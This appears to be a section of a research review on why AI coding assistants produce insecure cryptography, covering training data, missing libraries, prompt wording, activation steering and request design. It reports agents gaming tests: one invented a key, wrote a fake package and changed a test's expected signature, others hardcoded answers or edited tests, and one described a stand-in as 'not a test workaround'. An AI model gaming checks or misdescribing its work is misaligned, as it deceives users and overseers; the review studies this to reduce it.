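A developer who accepts AI-generated code because it passes the functional tests is somewhat less likely to get a vulnerable solution from the newer Claude models than from the previous generation. But many more solutions now pass, so the number of working, vulnerable ones has gone up. Checkmarx concludes that AI code is becoming less safe, because the gap between the share of Claude solutions that work and the share that are also secure grew from 38 percentage points to 63 in one generation. The earlier gap matches Zhao and colleagues' result for Claude 4 Sonnet in Claude Code, where 44% of solutions worked and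 6% were also secure. About 86% of the working solutions were therefore vulnerable, compared with at most 75% now.

These rates aren't specific to cryptography, because SusVibes covers 77 types of weakness. They also don't represent everyday code, since the tasks, as Checkmarx notes, are ones where the natural way to build the feature is flawed. The requests describe features without saying how to build them, so the flaws are poor defaults rather than departures from a design the user specified.

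Kabanov also tested whether the agents could check their own work. Having the agent list likely threats before coding raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure to 43–49%, and adding a security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. Checkmarx puts the cost of both steps at about 2.5 times that of writing the code alone, while Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports four to five times. In some of the failures Kabanov examined, the agent named the right defence in its list of threats but left it out of the code.

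Newer models have come out since. In October, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported slow progress, with Claude and GPT-6 at the top of Veracode's latest ranking.

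## Why the weaker choice is made, and what changes it

Few researchers name a scheme in their prompts, so there is little direct evidence on why an assistant would replace one. There are five main explanations for weak cryptographic choices, and each makes a different prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Old insecure examples in the training data | Models repeat weak patterns from public code, and cleaner data reduces them |
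| Invented or half-remembered library calls | Failures cluster around unfamiliar functions, and most cause visible errors |
| A missing library | The assistant uses the real library where it can and writes a stand-in where it can't |
| Security decisions left unstated | Stating the requirement fixes the code without any change to the model |
| Meeting the stated constraint but not the wider property | The item named in the prompt is right, but something next to it is wrong |

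A gap in the request can't explain why the code uses a weaker scheme, since the request names the scheme to use. But if the request doesn't mention nonces, that omission could explain why the program uses a fixed nonce.

### Old examples in the training data

Models learn to write code largely from public programs, many of which contain weak cryptography. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by giving two copies of a small, 1.3-billion-parameter model further training, called *fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned the first copy on 4.4 million Python functions. A static analyser flagged 4.98% of these functions, about a fifth of those for security flaws. Broken cryptography such as MD5 and SHA-1 was among the five most common security flaws. They fine-tuned the second copy on only the unflagged functions.

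Each copy then wrote its own version of the same 551,641 functions. The analyser flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first copy and 2.16% from the second. The two copies solved about the same share of standard programming problems. This is good evidence that flawed examples cause some of the flawed output.

The effect on security was smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the flagged problems concerned maintainability or coding practice. The published breakdown implies that security issues fell by about 45%, compared with 69% for issues of all kinds. This may be because the cleaning covered only the fine-tuning data, and the model had already been trained on two trillion tokens of other text. The same analyser cleaned the data and graded the output, so the experiment did not measure flaws that the analyser can't detect.

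Other evidence points the same way, but little of it concerns cryptography:

- Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, found that fine-tuning on secure examples removed more weaknesses than any of three prompting methods.
- *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a systematic review, cites an experiment in which a pattern planted in the training data reappeared in generated hardware code.
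- *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched code from real ChatGPT conversations and traced most of the cryptographic rule violations to MD5, SHA-1 and unauthenticated ciphers. A pattern search can't show whether the user had asked for MD5, or needed it only as a checksum.
- Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, trained one model on cleaned data and one on uncleaned data, then asked both to encrypt a string. Neither wrote any encryption, so there was nothing to compare.

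Rashidi's results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because recent models used a password hash in every new program although most of the older human answers did not. Newer guidance can evidently outweigh old examples. The training data may matter more where good examples are rare. Public code probably contains far more SHA-256 and PBKDF2 than Argon2id with a particular memory setting, so a model might choose the more familiar functions. None of these experiments tested that inference.

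### Library calls that do not work

When a model misremembers a library, the code it writes mostly seems to fail visibly. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026), most of the code failed to compile, and none of the programs that compiled had replaced the named algorithm with another.

Poor recall of function names can't be the whole problem either. The security-focused prompt in that experiment listed the exact functions to call, including `generate_nonce`, yet the resulting programs compiled no more often than those from the plain prompt.

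An incorrect API call could lead to weaker cryptography if an agent fixes the error by switching to a simpler library, but this is an inference.

### A library that cannot be installed

Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested what agents do when they can't get a package. The agents had to set up a software project so that its tests would run. Matter built projects that needed an unobtainable package, such as one on a private server that the agent had no password for. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement for the package or changed the tests.

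In a controlled comparison, SetupX, an agent system running the model Qwen3.5 Plus, did this in all 16 runs that had no rule against it. When Matter instead removed publicly available components, SetupX found and restored the real ones in all three projects, as the missing-library explanation predicts.

In one of Matter's cases, a test checked an incoming message's signature with a secret key that the agent didn't have. The agent searched for the key and tried to guess it. It then invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the expected signature in the test to match.

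Matter did not test what an agent does when a password-hashing library is missing, so the claim that it would write a function called `argon2id` that computes SHA-256 is an inference. Argon2 packages are public, and an agent with internet access can normally install one. The risk is probably greatest when the agent works in a sandbox without network access or needs an obscure package.

### Decisions that the request leaves open

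Evidence is mixed on whether adding a security requirement to the prompt helps, as it should if models write weak code because the requirement is missing. In *CIPHER* (2026), secure wording barely lowered the share of flawed programs. In the Java study, a list of misuse patterns eliminated GPT-5.5's detected mistakes.

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave models "governed" security requirements from a versioned collection, where each requirement has a fixed identifier and a source. A server selected requirements by matching words in the task. The requirements described properties, such as validating external input, and contained no code. They were more detailed than "make it secure", but they did not specify a design.

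Farinha used two benchmarks. For DualGauge, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 wrote 59 Python programs, and GPT-4o judged the test results. For BaxBench, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 28 web applications, each in a single reply, and the benchmark attacked the running applications with real exploits.

| | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 26 of 59 (44.1%) | 46 of 59 (78.0%) |
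| DualGauge: passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 (42.4%) | 20 of 59 (33.9%) |
| DualGauge: passed both | 12 of 59 (20.3%) | 18 of 59 (30.5%) |
| BaxBench: working applications with no successful exploit | 17 of 26 (65%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| BaxBench: working and secure, of all tasks | 17 of 28 (61%) | 18 of 28 (64%) |

The security gain on DualGauge is statistically clear (p < 0.001), but the increase in programs that both worked and were secure is not (p = 0.109). On BaxBench, the secure share of working applications rose from 65% to 86%, mainly because fewer applications worked. The number of secure ones grew by only one. With 28 tasks, Farinha's BaxBench test had only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 percentage points, so the lack of a clear gain in working, secure applications is weak evidence that there was no gain.

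Six BaxBench applications worked without the requirements and failed with them. Four of these were stricter than the tests allowed:

- One refused to start with the benchmark's 11-character secret.
- One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used "pass1".
- One rejected a request that contained an unknown field.
- One rejected a request that didn't state its content type.

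The first two are sensible precautions, so counting them as failures makes the secure code look worse than it is. The other two applications had ordinary errors. One rejected every valid input to a calculator-like function, and the other failed because it used a hash library that wasn't installed. Matter's agents wrote stand-ins for missing libraries, but this model didn't, probably because a model answering in a single reply gets no signal that a library is missing.

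Farinha wrote the collection of requirements, and 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks had already appeared in trial runs. The largest improvements were on weaknesses unrelated to cryptography, such as letting an attacker read files outside a permitted folder. One DualGauge task asked for a password hash with a fixed salt, which is a weakness, yet the resulting code passed all of that task's security tests.

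BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Farinha reproduces, imply that 65% of working applications were secure with no reminder, 78% with a reminder to follow best practices, and 85% with a prompt that named the weaknesses to avoid. Unstated requirements therefore explain part of the problem, but not the 15% of working applications that were insecure even though the prompt had named the weakness. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller benefit with older agents on SusVibes, where naming the type of weakness slightly increased the number of secure solutions but broke more of the features.

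### The stated constraint and the wider property

A model may follow the part of the design specified in the prompt but neglect what else the design needs to be secure. For example, in the Java study, asking GPT-4 for CBC mode eliminated ECB, but most programs used a predictable initialization vector.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap in a current coding agent. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 attempted each of 48 tasks in five separate sessions, with instructions to check that its code compiled and behaved as specified. On average, 94.2% of the programs worked and 87.1% were secure. For six tasks, the code was insecure in all five sessions, so asking again would not have helped. Adding a general request for security raised the secure share to 91.2% but lowered the working share to 88.8%.

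Agents that attend to unstated security needs seem to write more secure code. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared working solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B. The researchers marked where an agent planned for a security property, wrote code for it or tested it. All three were more common in the secure solutions, and writing the code had the strongest correlation with security (r = 0.469). The correlation doesn't establish a cause, since a more capable model may both plan more and write better code.

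Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Usability as a Weapon*, found that additional functional requirements can also lower the security of generated code.

This explanation fits partial failures well, such as AES-GCM with a repeated nonce. It accounts for replacing a whole scheme only if the model prioritizes another goal, such as making the program run. Some logs Matter published are consistent with the model doing so. One agent recalled a rule against writing stand-ins, then described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Matter cautions that such text may not reveal why an agent acted as it did. A simpler agent wrote stand-ins in all 24 runs when told to make the tests pass, and in all 24 when told only to report whether they passed, so the wording of the goal did not determine whether it wrote them.

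### CrypSteer: changing the choice inside the model

A model might write weak cryptography because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation in small models. Its method, CrypSteer, makes a model's code more secure without retraining the model or changing the prompt.

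The researchers built 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python. The two programs in a pair do the same job but differ in one of ten cryptographic decisions, such as whether a salt is random or constant. For each decision in each language, the researchers prepared 300 original programs, each in four layouts.

As a model reads a program, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every piece of text. Lu and colleagues averaged these numbers at one layer to get a single vector *h* for each program. The *repair vector* is the difference within a pair:

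d = h(secure) − h(misuse)

The surrounding code is the same in both programs, so the difference mainly reflects the repair. Averaging the four layouts of each original left 12,000 repair vectors.

Vectors for the same kind of repair pointed in similar directions across languages, but their lengths varied widely between kinds. The longest group was 14 to 23 times as long as the shortest, depending on the model, so a plain average would mostly follow the longest vectors. For example, the average of (20, 0) and (0, 1) is (10, 0.5), which points almost the same way as the first vector. Lu and colleagues therefore *normalised* each vector, dividing it by its length:

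u = d ÷ ‖d‖

The two example vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.5, 0.5), lies halfway between them.

Lu and colleagues then used *singular value decomposition*, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors. The first is the unit vector *v* that maximises

(1/N) Σ (uᵢ · v)²

where N is the number of repairs and uᵢ · v measures how far repair i points along v. Squaring gives v and −v the same score, so the calculation can't tell which way is more secure. They examined the first ten directions with both signs, and chose the one that matched the average repair in the most categories. While the model wrote new code, they added this direction to its activations at every step:

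h′ = h + σv

Here σ sets the size of the push, based on how much the model's activations vary between programs.

Each model wrote 6,000 programs with CrypSteer and 6,000 without it. A program counted as *valid* if it parsed or compiled and contained the necessary cryptographic steps. Lu and colleagues did not run the programs.

| Model | Secure, before → after | Gain (points) | Secure and valid, before → after |
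|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.08% → 77.08% | 15.00 | 47.52% → 57.18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.17% → 66.97% | 10.80 | 44.83% → 50.53% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 46.27% → 56.68% | 10.42 | 21.33% → 26.53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.87% → 68.72% | 6.85 | 55.83% → 60.87% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.23% → 69.52% | 5.28 | 50.58% → 52.90% |

(Gains come from unrounded rates.)

The share of valid programs fell in four of the five models, so the gains in the last column are smaller. Some individual choices also got worse. DeepSeek, for example, used a safe salt in 68.8% of relevant programs before the change and 62.8% after it.

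The gains persisted when Lu and colleagues calculated the direction from nine kinds of repair and tested it on the tenth. A direction learned partly from salts and key lengths could therefore improve the choice of hash function. This suggests, but doesn't show, that the models already represent the difference between safer and weaker cryptography in some general way and don't always use it. These models are also far smaller than the ones behind leading coding assistants. Users can't apply the method to a closed model because it requires access to the activations.

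CrypSteer also sets a low standard for "secure" code. In its training pairs, the secure program uses CBC instead of ECB, SHA-256 instead of SHA-1, or 100,000 iterations instead of 100. When grading new programs, CrypSteer accepted PBKDF2 with as few as 1,000 iterations. If a user asks for AES-GCM with a key from Argon2id, and the model writes AES-CBC with a key from 1,000 iterations of PBKDF2, both substitutions count as secure. A higher CrypSteer score therefore doesn't mean that a model is better at following a specified design.

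### What to put in a request

A user can close many of these gaps by writing a more complete request, for example:

```text
Write Python functions to encrypt and decrypt a file with AES-256-GCM.
Derive the key from a password with Argon2id: 64 MiB of memory,
3 passes, 4 lanes, 32-byte output.
Generate a new random 16-byte salt and 12-byte nonce for every file.
Store the salt, then the nonce, then the ciphertext and tag.
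Use the packages argon2-cffi and cryptography.
Do not write your own version of either algorithm, imitate a missing
package or add a fallback.
If you cannot do exactly this, stop and tell me why.
At the end, list every difference between this request and the code.
```

Researchers have tested some parts of this request more thoroughly than others.

**Scheme, parameters and library.** The evidence for naming the scheme is encouraging but limited to a few cases, such as the CBC prompts in Java and the Rust programs. Neither experiment asked for a password hash with a particular work factor. The Rust prompts also named the library, but the experiment had no comparison group without it. Stating the parameters and file layout is still worthwhile, if only because it makes independent tests possible.

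Matter tested a rule against writing a replacement for a missing package, which is close to a "no fallbacks" rule. With the rule in SetupX's prompt, 15 of 24 runs still produced passing tests, compared with all 16 without it. A rule in the project's documentation had even less effect, partly because many agents never opened the file. With that rule, 21 of 24 runs produced passing tests, compared with all 24 without it.

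**Stopping to report.** Matter then built a simpler agent to test combinations of rules and reporting tools on two models. This table shows how many of 16 impossible runs ended with passing tests:

| Instructions and tools | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
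| Policy that also forbids stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that also forbids stand-ins, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt to stop and explain | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

The results support telling the agent which behaviour is forbidden and giving it a way to stop. Luna obeyed the direct rule, which is the closest to the request above, and reported the problem every time. Qwen avoided using a stand-in in 13 runs, but each time it kept working until it reached the step limit.

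The surrounding product also affects the result. When Matter added the most effective combination to another agent system, Repo2Run, as a text command, all 16 runs still ended with passing tests. The combination worked only after Matter made reporting a built-in tool, replaced a prompt that stressed passing the tests, and removed a repeated reminder to pass them. People who use a commercial assistant usually can't change those parts.

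Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested reporting on a larger scale, giving eight models programming problems with faulty tests. The models cheated in 23.6% of runs by hardcoding answers or editing the tests. A brief instruction against cheating lowered this rate to 16.9%, a reporting tool to 15.0%, and a written policy to 9.7%. The policy and the tool together lowered it to 5.3%, with no detectable drop in the share of problems solved, and six of the eight models stopped cheating completely.

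Asking the agent to list, at the end, where its code differs from the design takes little effort, but an agent that has misunderstood the design may leave out the difference that matters. Matter and Gomez tested reporting during the work, not a list afterwards. Matter also counted every run with passing tests as cheating, whether or not the agent mentioned the stand-in in its closing explanation, so the results don't show how often an agent made a substitution without disclosing it.

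Repeating the design when asking for later changes is also sensible. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed programs through ten rounds of revision. Even when the prompts asked for better security, only 27% of the rounds produced a net improvement, and most of those were among the first three. Later rounds often added subtler flaws. The experiment did not test whether restating a design prevents this.
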